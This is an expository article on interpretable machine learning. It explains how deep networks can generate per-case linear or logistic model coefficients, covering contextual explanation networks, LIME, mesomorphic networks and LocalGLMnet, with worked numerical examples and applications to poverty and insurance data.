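# Interpretable prediction with linear models that a deep network generates for each case

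## Background: from one linear model for everyone to one for each case

A linear model predicts by multiplying each measured property of a case by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adding up the results. Statisticians have relied on such models for two centuries, partly because the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. Deep neural networks often predict better, especially from images and text, but their calculations involve too many learned numbers, often millions, for anyone to follow by hand. In one family of systems that combines the two, a deep network generates a separate set of coefficients for each case, and a small linear or logistic model uses them to make the prediction.

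*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) illustrates the idea with the task of identifying poor households from survey answers and a satellite image of the area. The survey answers are the attributes, the human-readable variables that the small linear model weighs. The image is the context, the input from which the network generates that model. The network is the coefficient generator, and the linear model it produces for each household is the generated model. In some systems the context and the attributes are the same variables. Designers offer the coefficients as the explanation of the prediction, but whether they explain it depends first on what a coefficient means in an ordinary regression.

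### Linear and logistic regression

For attributes $x_1,\dots,x_p$, linear regression predicts a number by the formula

$$\hat y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p .$$

The numbers $w_j$ are the coefficients. The intercept $b$ is the prediction for a case whose attributes are all zero. Least squares, the usual way to choose the coefficients and intercept, minimises the sum of the squared differences between predictions and observed outcomes. Legendre published the method and Gauss later justified it (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Context-Adaptive Inference*).

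Molnar, in *Example*, fits such a model to the number of bicycles that people rent on a given day. The coefficient for temperature is 110.7, so each extra degree adds about 111 rentals to the prediction if nothing else changes. Rain, snow or storm lowers the prediction by 1,901.5 compared with good weather. Each attribute contributes its coefficient times its value, and the prediction is the sum of these contributions and the intercept. A reader can therefore work out that the model predicts about 800 fewer rentals on a stormy day than on a fine day ten degrees cooler.

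Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, and there a plain weighted sum is awkward, because nothing stops it from falling below 0 or rising above 1. Logistic regression keeps the sum but treats it as a score, the logit, and turns the score into a probability:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p, \qquad P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95% and 4 gives 98%. The same increase in the logit can therefore change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds about 3. If attribute $j$ has the logistic coefficient $w_j$, one more unit of it multiplies the odds, $P/(1-P)$, by exactly $e^{w_j}$, whatever the starting probability. With more than two possible outcomes, each outcome gets its own score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add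 up to one.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, take two criteria for a readable model from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A person can work through the model in a limited time, and its inputs and parameters have an intuitive meaning. Whether a linear model meets the first criterion depends on its size. A linear model with thousands of attributes is no easier to understand than a compact neural network, whereas a sparse one, in which most coefficients are zero, fits on a page. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, likewise argue that users cannot be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if they can see every weight.

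### When one set of coefficients fails

A model can be short and legible and still be wrong about the household it describes. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in developing countries, estimate a family's wealth from its possessions. Rutstein (2008), in *The DHS Wealth Index*, notes that owning chickens may go with more wealth in the countryside and with less in towns. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 households have these average wealth scores:

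| | No chickens | Chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 2 (20 households) | 4 (80 households) |
| Town | 8 (80 households) | 6 (20 households) |

Let $x$ be 1 for a household with chickens and 0 otherwise. Least squares on all 200 households gives $\hat y = 6.8 - 2.4x$. Chickens appear to be a sign of poverty everywhere because most households that keep them live in the poorer villages. The model predicts 6.8 for villagers without chickens, the poorest group, whose true value is 2.

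An analyst might add a second attribute, $t$, equal to 1 in towns. The fit becomes $\hat y = 3.6 + 4t + 0x$. The predictions improve a good deal, but the coefficient for chickens is now zero, the average of $+2$ and $-2$, and it is true of neither place. Only the product of the two attributes repairs it:

$$\hat y = 2 + 2x + 6t - 4xt = (2+6t) + (2-4t)\,x .$$

In the second form, the coefficient of $x$ is $2-4t$, so it depends on where the household lives. An analyst can write this model by hand when there is only one yes-or-no context variable. But 50 attributes and 40 context variables give 2,000 products of an attribute and a context variable, even without terms for thresholds or curves. And if the context is a satellite image, the analyst has no list of variables to multiply by the attributes.

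An alternative is to fit a separate model to each group, but each model then learns only from its own group's cases, so small groups get poor estimates. Rutstein also points out that separate urban and rural indexes are not comparable. Households near the bottom of the urban ranking may be richer than households anywhere in the rural one, so a government that treated the two rankings as equivalent could move money from the countryside to the towns. To make them comparable, Rutstein built the two indexes separately and then rescaled both to a common national one.

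### Older ways to let coefficients vary

Statisticians and neural-network researchers found several ways to vary the coefficients without cutting the data into isolated pieces. Locally weighted regression does it by fitting a fresh line at every point of interest. To predict at $x_0$, Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, gives each data point a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x_0$ and then solves an ordinary least-squares problem with those weights:

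$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta_1}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} W\!\left(\frac{x_k-x_0}{h}\right)\left(y_k-\beta_0-\beta_1x_k\right)^2, \qquad W(u)=\left(1-|u|^3\right)^3 \text{ for } |u|<1,$$

and $W(u)=0$ beyond that. The width $h$ is the distance from $x_0$ to the point that closes off a chosen fraction $f$ of the data. A point halfway out has a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way out has 0.02. A larger $f$ steadies the fitted curve but can flatten real features. Cleveland suggests values between 0.2 and 0.8, and adds a second stage that refits the line after cutting the weights of outliers.

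A single line would not adequately describe Cleveland's data on 158 workers in lead smelters. Blood lead levels rose along a curve with the reading of a simpler screening test until the reading reached 400 micrograms per decilitre, then stayed flat. The coefficient for the test reading is therefore clearly positive for workers with readings below that point and about zero for those above it.

*Locally-weighted regression* (1988) extended the method to several variables, but neighbourhoods are hard to keep local when there are many variables. If cases spread evenly over ten attributes, a box-shaped neighbourhood that holds a tenth of them must span about 79% of the range of every attribute.

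A mixture of experts keeps a small set of models and learns which to use where. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, train several "expert" networks together with a gating network that assigns each case a set of proportions $p_j$, which add up to one. With linear experts, the combined prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_j p_j(c)\,(b_j + w_j\cdot x), \qquad p_j(c) = \frac{e^{s_j(c)}}{\sum_i e^{s_i(c)}},$$

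where $s_j(c)$ is the gating network's score for expert $j$. The gate typically receives the same input as the experts, but it need not: *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* allows it a different one, and that is already the separation of context from attributes.

The choice of training error decides whether an individual expert means anything. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two experts with equal proportions put out 0 and 20. Their blend is perfect, so an error computed on the blend is zero, although both experts are badly wrong. Jacobs and colleagues therefore charge each expert for its own mistake, $\sum_j p_j\,(y-\hat y_j)^2$, which comes to 100 here. Each expert then has to produce the whole answer instead of patching up what the others leave. In their experiments they used a variant that works better,

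$$E = -\log \sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac12 (y-\hat y_j)^2},$$

because early in training it moves the best-fitting expert fastest. They tested the system on four vowels from 75 speakers, each recording reduced to two frequencies, with experts that could draw only straight boundaries. Mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as conventional networks, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. Only two or three experts stayed in use.

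Varying-coefficient models drop the fixed set of experts and make every coefficient a function:

$$y = \beta_0(c) + \beta_1(c)\,x_1 + \dots + \beta_p(c)\,x_p + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error. Hastie and Tibshirani (1993), in *Varying-Coefficient Models*, set out the general class, with coefficients that change smoothly with other variables. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, trace the form back to a 1991 work by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu. Their own examples include infant mortality in China, where the influence of each risk factor shifted over the decades after 1949, so that a logistic regression with constant coefficients would have averaged over several different countries, in effect.

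Fan and Zhang estimate the functions at one value of $c$ by weighted least squares, giving more weight to cases with closer contexts, much as Cleveland did. But they measure closeness only in $c$, usually one variable such as time, while the attributes enter linearly and can be more numerous. A wider neighbourhood lowers the variance of the estimates but raises their bias wherever the coefficient functions curve. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) represents each $\beta_j$ as a sum of decision trees, so the model can handle many context variables at once.

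### What a deep network adds

These methods need a context that someone has already reduced to a few numbers or, with a mixture, a range of cases that a handful of experts can cover. A deep network removes both limits. It can take in the pixels of a satellite image, the text of a doctor's notes or several hundred laboratory values, learn which features matter, and output a full vector of coefficients $\theta=f(c)$. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the generated models predict the observed outcomes well across all the training cases. Nobody has to define a distance between two images, and a new case needs only one pass through the network, with no refitting. Yao and colleagues treat this as the far end of a progression that starts with varying-coefficient models, since the formula is the same and only the way of learning $f$ has changed.

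Each training case has only one outcome, which cannot determine a whole set of coefficients. A village household with chickens and a score of 4 fits $2+2x$, $4+0x$ and $0+4x$ equally well. Yao and colleagues call the estimation of separate parameters from a single observation ill-posed unless some structure, such as smoothness or sparsity, ties the cases together. Kernel methods impose that structure explicitly through the width of the neighbourhood, while in a deep network it depends on the architecture and training and is much harder to inspect.

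### The rival approach: explaining a black box afterwards

Generated linear models are built-in explanations, meaning that the model a person reads also makes the prediction. Post-hoc explanations, computed after training, describe the behaviour of a model that is usually too complex to follow. Marcinkevičs and Vogt take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "interpretable" only for the built-in kind.

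The best-known post-hoc method that yields a linear model is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It needs nothing from the black box $f$ except its outputs. LIME first describes the case in readable terms, for instance by which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. It then makes several thousand altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random, runs $f$ on every copy, and gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs. The chosen explanation is

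$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{\tilde x} \pi(\tilde c)\,\bigl(f(\tilde c)-g(\tilde x)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(\tilde c)=e^{-D(c,\tilde c)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the readable description of an altered copy, $\tilde c$ is the copy itself in the form that $f$ takes, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid more than $K$ nonzero coefficients, and since the exact problem is then intractable, they pick $K$ features with the lasso, a regression method that drives many coefficients to zero, and fit those by least squares.

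LIME has helped to find faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that would be useless elsewhere.

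The fitted coefficients can depend strongly on the width $\sigma$, even when the black box stays the same. Suppose the black box reproduces the four averages in the table exactly, and we want to explain its prediction for a village household with chickens. Let the altered copies be the four combinations of village or town with chickens or none, and let a copy's weight fall by a factor $q$ for each attribute that differs from the original. Without a limit on sparsity, the fitted coefficient for chickens is $2(1-q)/(1+q)$. A narrow neighbourhood with $q=0.1$ gives 1.6, close to the village value of 2. A wide one with $q=0.9$ gives 0.1, so chickens seem to hardly matter.

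Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may also be no good linear fit at any practical width. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in the readable terms at all. For example, no choice of visible patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro.

The black box makes the prediction, and the fitted model $g$ is used only to explain it. If $g$ predicts 4 for a household and the black box predicts 6, the household is treated as a 6, even though the coefficients shown to the user produce a 4. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' main objection to post-hoc methods is that the predictor and its explanation are learned separately and never affect each other. This separation also lets LIME work on any model, including one that its user did not build and cannot retrain. However, it means that the quality of the fit has to be measured each time. Yao and colleagues advise reporting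 how the neighbourhood was defined and how much of the black box's variation within it the linear model reproduces.

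## A network that produces the coefficients of a linear model

A contextual explanation network, unlike LIME, makes its predictions with the linear model itself. Al-Shedivat and colleagues circulated this design in 2017 and published the journal version in 2020. Later designs apply it to ordinary tables, using each row as both context and attributes.

### From context to coefficients to prediction

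Each training case consists of a context $c$, attributes $x$ and an outcome $y$. The designer chooses which information goes into the context and which into the attributes, and the two can overlap. For film reviews, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used the sequence of words as the context. The attributes were the review's topics, which a separate topic model had extracted from the text.

Almost any data can serve as context, since nobody has to interpret it. The attributes must be understandable to people and must help to predict the outcome within each context. For example, if the images separate towns from villages, the survey answers must still separate poor households from better-off ones within a town and within a village.

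In the general form of the design, the coefficient generator outputs a probability distribution over possible linear models. Write $\theta$ for the intercept and the coefficients together. The predicted probability of an outcome is

$$P(y\mid x,c)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta .$$

The integral averages the probability of $y$ under the linear model with coefficients $\theta$, weighting each $\theta$ by its probability in the context $c$. The context affects the prediction only through $\theta$.

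Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two logistic models for poverty are possible, one urban and one rural, and that a household has the attributes $x=(1,\ 0.5)$:

| | Urban model | Rural model |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Contribution of the first attribute | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Contribution of the second attribute | −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Logit | 0.9 | 0.25 |
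| Probability of being poor | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The same survey answers lead to different predictions and explanations. The second attribute counts against poverty in town but towards it in the countryside. If the image is ambiguous and the generator gives the urban model a probability of 70%, the prediction is $0.7\times0.71+0.3\times0.56\approx0.67$. The explanation is also a distribution over the two models. For a prediction of "poor", Bayes' rule raises the share of the urban model from 70% to 75%, because that model gave the outcome the higher probability.

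Al-Shedivat and colleagues use a simpler, deterministic version in their experiments. The generator puts all the probability on a single value, $\theta=f(c)$, and the integral disappears:

$$P(y\mid x,c)=P\bigl(y\mid x,\ \theta=f(c)\bigr).$$

Each forward pass through the network yields one set of coefficients. In some designs, the network must build the coefficients from a small dictionary of learned vectors. Yao and colleagues treat the deterministic and probabilistic versions as the two basic ways a context can set a model's parameters.

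The simplification matters when the context is ambiguous. For a household with attributes $(2,\ -1)$, the urban model gives a probability of 0.96 and the rural model gives 0.31. Averaging the two predictions equally gives 0.64. If a deterministic generator instead averages the coefficients, it produces an intercept of −0.2 and coefficients of 0.75 and 0.05, which give a prediction of 0.78. A reader would conclude that the second attribute hardly matters, although it matters in both the urban and rural models.

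With more than two outcomes, the generator produces an intercept and a row of coefficients for each:

$$P(y=k\mid x,c)=\frac{e^{\,b_k(c)+w_k(c)\cdot x}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\,b_j(c)+w_j(c)\cdot x}} .$$

The network produces $m(p+1)$ numbers per case for $p$ attributes and $m$ outcomes, so 10 outcomes and 65 attributes would need 660. Only the differences between the outcomes' coefficients affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to an attribute's coefficient for every outcome cancels out in the fraction. If an attribute has a coefficient of 2 for "poor" and 3 for "not poor", a higher value of the attribute makes "poor" less likely, even though both coefficients are positive. Readers therefore have to compare an attribute's coefficient for one outcome with its coefficients for the others.

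### Training without correct coefficients

The training data contain outcomes but no correct coefficients for the network to copy. Training chooses the network's weights, here called $\phi$, by minimising the average negative log-likelihood, which is low when the generated models give the observed outcomes high probabilities:

$$L(\phi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\ \theta=f_\phi(c_i)\bigr).$$

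Al-Shedivat and colleagues add penalties on large coefficients, which they consider important for both accuracy and interpretability.

The urban household with attributes $(1,\ 0.5)$ shows how an outcome changes the coefficients. If the household is in fact poor, its loss is $-\log 0.71\approx0.34$. For a logistic model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the outcome, here $0.71-1=-0.29$. Multiplying by the attribute values gives the derivatives for the individual coefficients:

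$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=-0.29,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=-0.29\times1=-0.29,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=-0.29\times0.5\approx-0.14 .$$

All three derivatives are negative, so the loss falls if the intercept and both coefficients rise. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, uses these derivatives to update the generator's parameters $\phi$. Every case uses the same $\phi$, so the update also changes the coefficients for other households with similar images.

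Training on one household can only change the coefficients in the direction set by that household's attribute values. Households with similar images but different survey answers change them in other directions, and together they can determine all three coefficients. Separating context from attributes helps because it allows many different attribute values to occur in nearly the same context.

The system is also limited in what it can represent, because for a fixed image the logit is exactly linear in the survey answers. If owning a bicycle signals wealth only in households without a car, no set of coefficients can express that unless the image shows which households have cars. The benefit is that raising an attribute by one unit while the image stays the same changes the logit by exactly that attribute's coefficient.

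### When the context and the attributes are the same table row

Many data sets, such as a bank's table with one row per customer, have no image or text to serve as a separate context. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use each row both as input to the coefficient generator and as input to the linear model it produces. "Mesomorphic" is a chemistry term for matter in an intermediate phase, such as liquid crystals, and here it describes a model that is both deep and linear.

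For a numerical outcome, the prediction is

$$\hat y=b(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j(x)\,x_j ,$$

and for classification the network outputs one intercept and one row of coefficients per class, followed by a softmax. The generator is a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input. By default it has two such blocks with 128 units per layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)+\lambda\,\lVert w(x_i)\rVert_1\Bigr],$$

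where $\ell$ is the prediction error and the second term is the sum of the absolute values of the generated coefficients, with a default $\lambda$ of 0.1. The penalty favours models in which many coefficients are close to zero.

Using the same row for both purposes removes the restriction to linear effects. The coefficient for the bicycle can depend on whether the household has a car, and the system can be as flexible as an ordinary deep network. Kadra and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy compared with the same residual network used as a black box.

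However, the coefficients become harder to determine and interpret. Two customers with different attributes now also have different contexts, so no context contains several cases with different attributes from which to determine its coefficients. Only the network's tendency to treat similar rows similarly links the coefficients of different cases, and that may not be enough. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) trained a mesomorphic network that predicted well with almost nothing but its intercept. Changing an attribute also changes the coefficients, so a coefficient is no longer automatically the local slope.

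Kadra and colleagues explain a prediction by the contribution of each attribute, $w_j(x)\,x_j$. They justify the formula by asking how much the output of the linear model would change if attribute $j$ were set to zero:

$$\Bigl(b+\sum_k w_kx_k\Bigr)-\Bigl(b+\sum_{k\ne j}w_kx_k\Bigr)=w_j\,x_j .$$

For classification, the identity holds for the logits. In the experiments, every numerical attribute is standardised to a mean of zero, so setting an attribute to zero replaces it with its average. If a customer's income is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its coefficient is 0.4, income contributes 0.6. If the customer's income is exactly average, it contributes zero, however large the coefficient. The calculation also keeps the original customer's coefficients, although the network would generate new ones for a customer with a different income.

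Averaging the absolute contributions over all cases ranks the attributes for the whole data set. Odour ranked first on a data set of mushrooms, where it alone is enough to tell edible from poisonous ones with more than 98.5% accuracy. For a census data set, the network took 0.02 seconds to produce predictions with explanations. SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the attributes by rules from game theory, took 565 seconds when applied to the same kind of network.

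To see whether a generated model is valid beyond the single case for which the network produced it, Kadra and colleagues used a standard toy problem with two attributes. The points of the two classes form interlocking half-moons, which no straight line can separate. The full system classified every point correctly. But each point also has its own generated linear model, whose boundary between the classes is a straight line. The test takes the line belonging to one point, uses it to classify that point's nearest neighbours, and repeats this for all points:

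| Number of neighbours | Classified correctly by the point's own line |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 77% |

The neighbours came from both half-moons, so a line with all of them on one side could not score well. Accuracy falls with distance, as expected of a local model, but even among the 10 nearest neighbours the line misclassifies about one in six. Kadra and colleagues do not give the accuracy of a single line fitted to all the points, which would show how much of the 84% accuracy comes from adapting the line to each point. The test also checks only which side of the line the neighbours fall on. Lines with quite different slopes, and so different coefficients, can classify the same few points equally well.

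### LocalGLMnet: the same idea in insurance statistics

*LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021) starts from the generalized linear model, a standard tool for setting insurance premiums. The model applies a link function $g$ to the expected outcome $\mu$ and sets the result equal to a weighted sum of the attributes. Logistic regression is one example. For counts, such as the number of claims a driver makes in a year, analysts usually choose the logarithm as the link, which keeps the expected number positive. A coefficient of 0.2 then means that one more unit of the attribute multiplies the expected number of claims by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$.

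LocalGLMnet keeps this form and lets a deep network set the coefficients:

$$g(\mu(x))=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j(x)\,x_j .$$

Apart from the link function, the main difference from the mesomorphic formula is the intercept. A mesomorphic network generates a new intercept for each case, while LocalGLMnet uses the same $\beta_0$ for every case, so it cannot make the whole prediction with the intercept. A case whose attributes are all zero also gets the same prediction whatever coefficients the network generates. Richman and Wüthrich therefore advise against the usual practice of coding one category, such as one region, as all zeros, because the coefficients could not capture any effect of that category. They give every category its own column instead.

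Even with a fixed intercept, the meaning of the coefficients can be ambiguous. Richman and Wüthrich point out that the network could learn $\beta_1(x)=x_2/x_1$, which would make the supposed contribution of the first attribute, $\beta_1(x)\,x_1$, equal to the second attribute. They did not encounter this problem in their tests.

In one of those tests they knew the right answer, because they had generated the data themselves. The expected outcome depended on six of eight attributes:

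$$\mu(x)=\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac14x_2^2+\tfrac12|x_3|\sin(2x_3)+\tfrac12x_4x_5+\tfrac18x_5^2x_6 .$$

The experiment used 100,000 cases for training and another 100,000 for testing, with random noise of variance 1 added to the outcomes. An ordinary linear model had a mean squared error of 1.527 on the test cases. LocalGLMnet's error was 1.005, close to the true formula's 0.996.

The coefficients were sensible too. The one for $x_1$ stayed near ½, and those for the irrelevant $x_7$ and $x_8$ stayed near zero, even though $x_8$ was correlated with $x_2$. For the squared term $-x_2^2/4$, the matching coefficient on $x_2$ is $-x_2/4$. At $x_2=2$ this coefficient is −0.5, but the slope of the term is −1, so someone who read the coefficient as the effect of a small change would be wrong by a factor of two. Products of attributes don't have unique coefficients. The term $\tfrac12x_4x_5$ fits equally well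 as a coefficient of $\tfrac12x_5$ on $x_4$ or of $\tfrac12x_4$ on $x_5$, and the trained network divided it between the two.

Generated coefficients never equal zero exactly, so an analyst needs a rule for when to drop an attribute. Richman and Wüthrich add a column of random numbers to the data and measure how far its coefficients fall from zero. In the synthetic test, $x_7$ could serve as this column. Its coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.046, which gives a band of about ±0.15 at the strict significance level they chose. Of the other attributes, only $x_8$ had coefficients that stayed inside the band. Richman and Wüthrich also retrain the network without the attribute and check that the error does not rise, because an attribute with a coefficient of zero can still influence the coefficients of the others.

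Richman and Wüthrich then applied the method to French motor insurance, with about 610,000 policies for training and 68,000 for testing. They measured the error by the Poisson deviance, a standard measure of misfit for counts, given here in hundredths:

| Model | Deviance on the test policies |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 25.445 |
| Ordinary deep network | 23.873 |
| LocalGLMnet | 23.945 |
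| LocalGLMnet without the superfluous attributes | 23.912 |

The full LocalGLMnet achieves about 95% of the deep network's improvement over a constant prediction, and the reduced version about 98%. The reduced version omits the two random columns, as well as vehicle power and an area code that population density already explained almost completely. The coefficients also show an interaction between a driver's age and the bonus-malus level, a score that starts at 100 for new drivers and falls with each accident-free year. Since young drivers have not had time to earn a low score, the same score means different things at different ages.

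Insurance researchers have continued to use the model. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) includes two versions of LocalGLMnet, one for the number of claims and one for their size. The network weights start from the coefficients of ordinary generalized linear models instead of random values.

### Predicting poverty in Uganda

The insurance data again use one row as both the context and the attributes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used the poverty problem, with data from Uganda, to test the version that takes a separate context. Each case is a cluster of households, with satellite images of 400 by 400 pixels as the context and 65 variables from a living standards survey as the attributes. According to the main text, they used 500 clusters for training and 142 for testing.

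With so few cases, training a large image network from scratch would have led to overfitting. Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead used one that other researchers had trained to predict how bright an area is at night, and kept its weights fixed. This network turns each image into 4,096 numbers. A small trainable network converts these into proportions for blending 16 linear models of the survey variables. The linear models are learned at the same time as the small network.

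| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% | 82.2 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Images and survey | 77.4% | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | Images and survey | 77.9% | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | Images and survey | 81.5% | 84.2 |

AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the model gives a randomly chosen poor cluster a higher score than a randomly chosen cluster that is not poor. The contextual network has the highest accuracy, but the mixture of experts, which blends the predictions of its linear models instead of their coefficients, has a slightly higher AUC. The weak result for images alone suggests that much of the contextual network's performance comes from the survey variables.

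These differences are small for a test of this size. On 142 clusters, the gap of 5.8 percentage points between the contextual network and logistic regression on the survey is about eight clusters. Sampling error alone gives each accuracy a 95% margin of error of six or seven points. An appendix describes five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split. That would test the system once on each of the 642 clusters and reduce the margin to about three points, which would make the advantage over logistic regression more convincing.

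The trained network could choose from 16 linear models but nearly always chose one of two. It tended to pick the first for areas marked as urban in the survey and the second for rural ones. A map shows that it chose the first mostly around the major cities, where the night lights are also brightest. The two models give quite different weights to some survey variables, including the reliability of the water source and the proportion of houses with walls of unburnt brick.

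The network learned this division from the images, but the survey already records which clusters are urban. An analyst could therefore fit a logistic regression with separate urban and rural coefficients by hand, as in the chicken example. Al-Shedivat and colleagues did not compare their model with such a regression, so it is unclear whether the satellite images improved on the survey's urban-or-rural variable.

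## Limiting the number of models and the attributes they use

An unrestricted generator produces different coefficients for every case. For a thousand households with 65 survey answers each, it produces a thousand intercepts and 65,000 coefficients. A reader can check the arithmetic for any one household, but cannot easily tell from such a list what the network has learned about poverty in general, or whether two neighbours' coefficients differ for a good reason. Al-Shedivat and colleagues add that an unrestricted generator may produce unstable, overfitted models. Designers therefore restrict either the set of models the generator can produce or the number of attributes each model uses.

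### Building every model from a dictionary

A dictionary consists of $K$ vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, each with its own intercept and coefficients. Training adjusts them together with the network. For each context the network outputs only $K$ weights, and the generated model is the weighted average of the vectors:

$$\theta(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(c)\,\theta_k,\qquad \alpha_k(c)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(c)=1 .$$

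Suppose there are two vectors, $(2,\,-1)$ and $(0.5,\ 1.5)$, with intercepts of zero, and the network gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The generated coefficients are then

$$0.8\,(2,\,-1)+0.2\,(0.5,\ 1.5)=(1.7,\,-0.5).$$

A case with attributes $(1,\ 2)$ has a logit of $1.7-1.0=0.7$ and a probability of 0.67.

With two vectors, the weight on the first is enough to identify each generated model. A reader could sort a thousand cases by that weight and see which contexts lie at either end. With 16 vectors and 65 attributes, the dictionary has 1,056 numbers, and each case adds 16 weights instead of 66 new coefficients.

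Al-Shedivat and colleagues used a dictionary of 16 vectors for the film reviews, with topics as the attributes. In two of the vectors, a topic with words such as "disney" and "family" had the opposite weight to one with words such as "violence" and "nudity", and the two topics' weights were negatively correlated across the whole dictionary. An analyst can look through 16 vectors for such patterns, which would be hard to find in 25,000 separate explanations.

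The designer has to choose $K$, the number of vectors in the dictionary. With one vector the system is an ordinary linear model, and larger dictionaries bring it closer to the flexibility of a deep network. A small L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the vectors' entries, shrinks unneeded vectors towards zero. In the Uganda study the generator relied on two vectors out of 16. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) gives the total as 32.

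A dictionary vector may not be the model for any case. If no household has a weight above 0.8 on the vector $(2,\,-1)$, no household's prediction uses those coefficients. Training could also have found two vectors further apart that, with less extreme weights, give exactly the same models. The vectors are easiest to interpret when the generator puts nearly all of each case's weight on one vector, as it did in Uganda.

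### Why averaging predictions is different

A mixture of experts can use the same two vectors and weights, but it averages the experts' probabilities instead of their coefficients. For the attributes $(1,\ 2)$, the expert with coefficients $(2,\,-1)$ has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.50, and the other expert has a logit of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97. The mixture predicts $0.8\times0.50+0.2\times0.97\approx0.59$, compared with 0.67 from the dictionary.

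The two methods also respond differently when an attribute changes. In the following table the context, the weights and the first attribute stay the same, and only the second attribute changes:

| Second attribute | Logit with averaged coefficients | Logit with averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.20 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

With averaged coefficients, each extra unit lowers the logit by 0.5, as the generated coefficient indicates. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the first extra unit raises the logit by 0.09, and the next two lower it by 0.42 and 0.78. No single coefficient can describe these changes, so a reader would have to study both experts and how they combine. But averaged coefficients can mislead when the context is ambiguous, as with the urban and rural poverty models.

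The difference comes from the logistic function. When the outcome is a number and the experts are linear, averaging their predictions gives

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\,(b_k+w_k\cdot x)=\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kb_k\Bigr)+\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kw_k\Bigr)\cdot x ,$$

which is the same as averaging their coefficients. A linear mixture of experts for house prices, for example, also leaves one linear model per case to read, provided that its gate does not depend on the attributes.

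### Low-rank generators

Some later models use a looser version of the dictionary. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, write the generated coefficients as

$$\theta(c)=z(c)^{\top}Q ,$$

where the network outputs the $K$ numbers in $z(c)$ and each of the $K$ rows of the matrix $Q$ is a coefficient vector. If $K$ is smaller than the number of coefficients, the generated models can vary in at most $K$ independent directions. This is what "low-rank" means. A dictionary is the special case in which the entries of $z(c)$ are non-negative and add up to one.

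Without those two conditions, the generator can produce coefficients outside the range of the original vectors. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on $(2,\,-1)$ and $(0.5,\ 1.5)$ give $(2.75,\,-2.25)$. Free weights can produce any pair of coefficients in this example, so the matrix restricts nothing. It restricts the generated models only when it has fewer rows than coefficients. The individual rows also lose their meaning, because replacing two of them with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights gives the same generated models.

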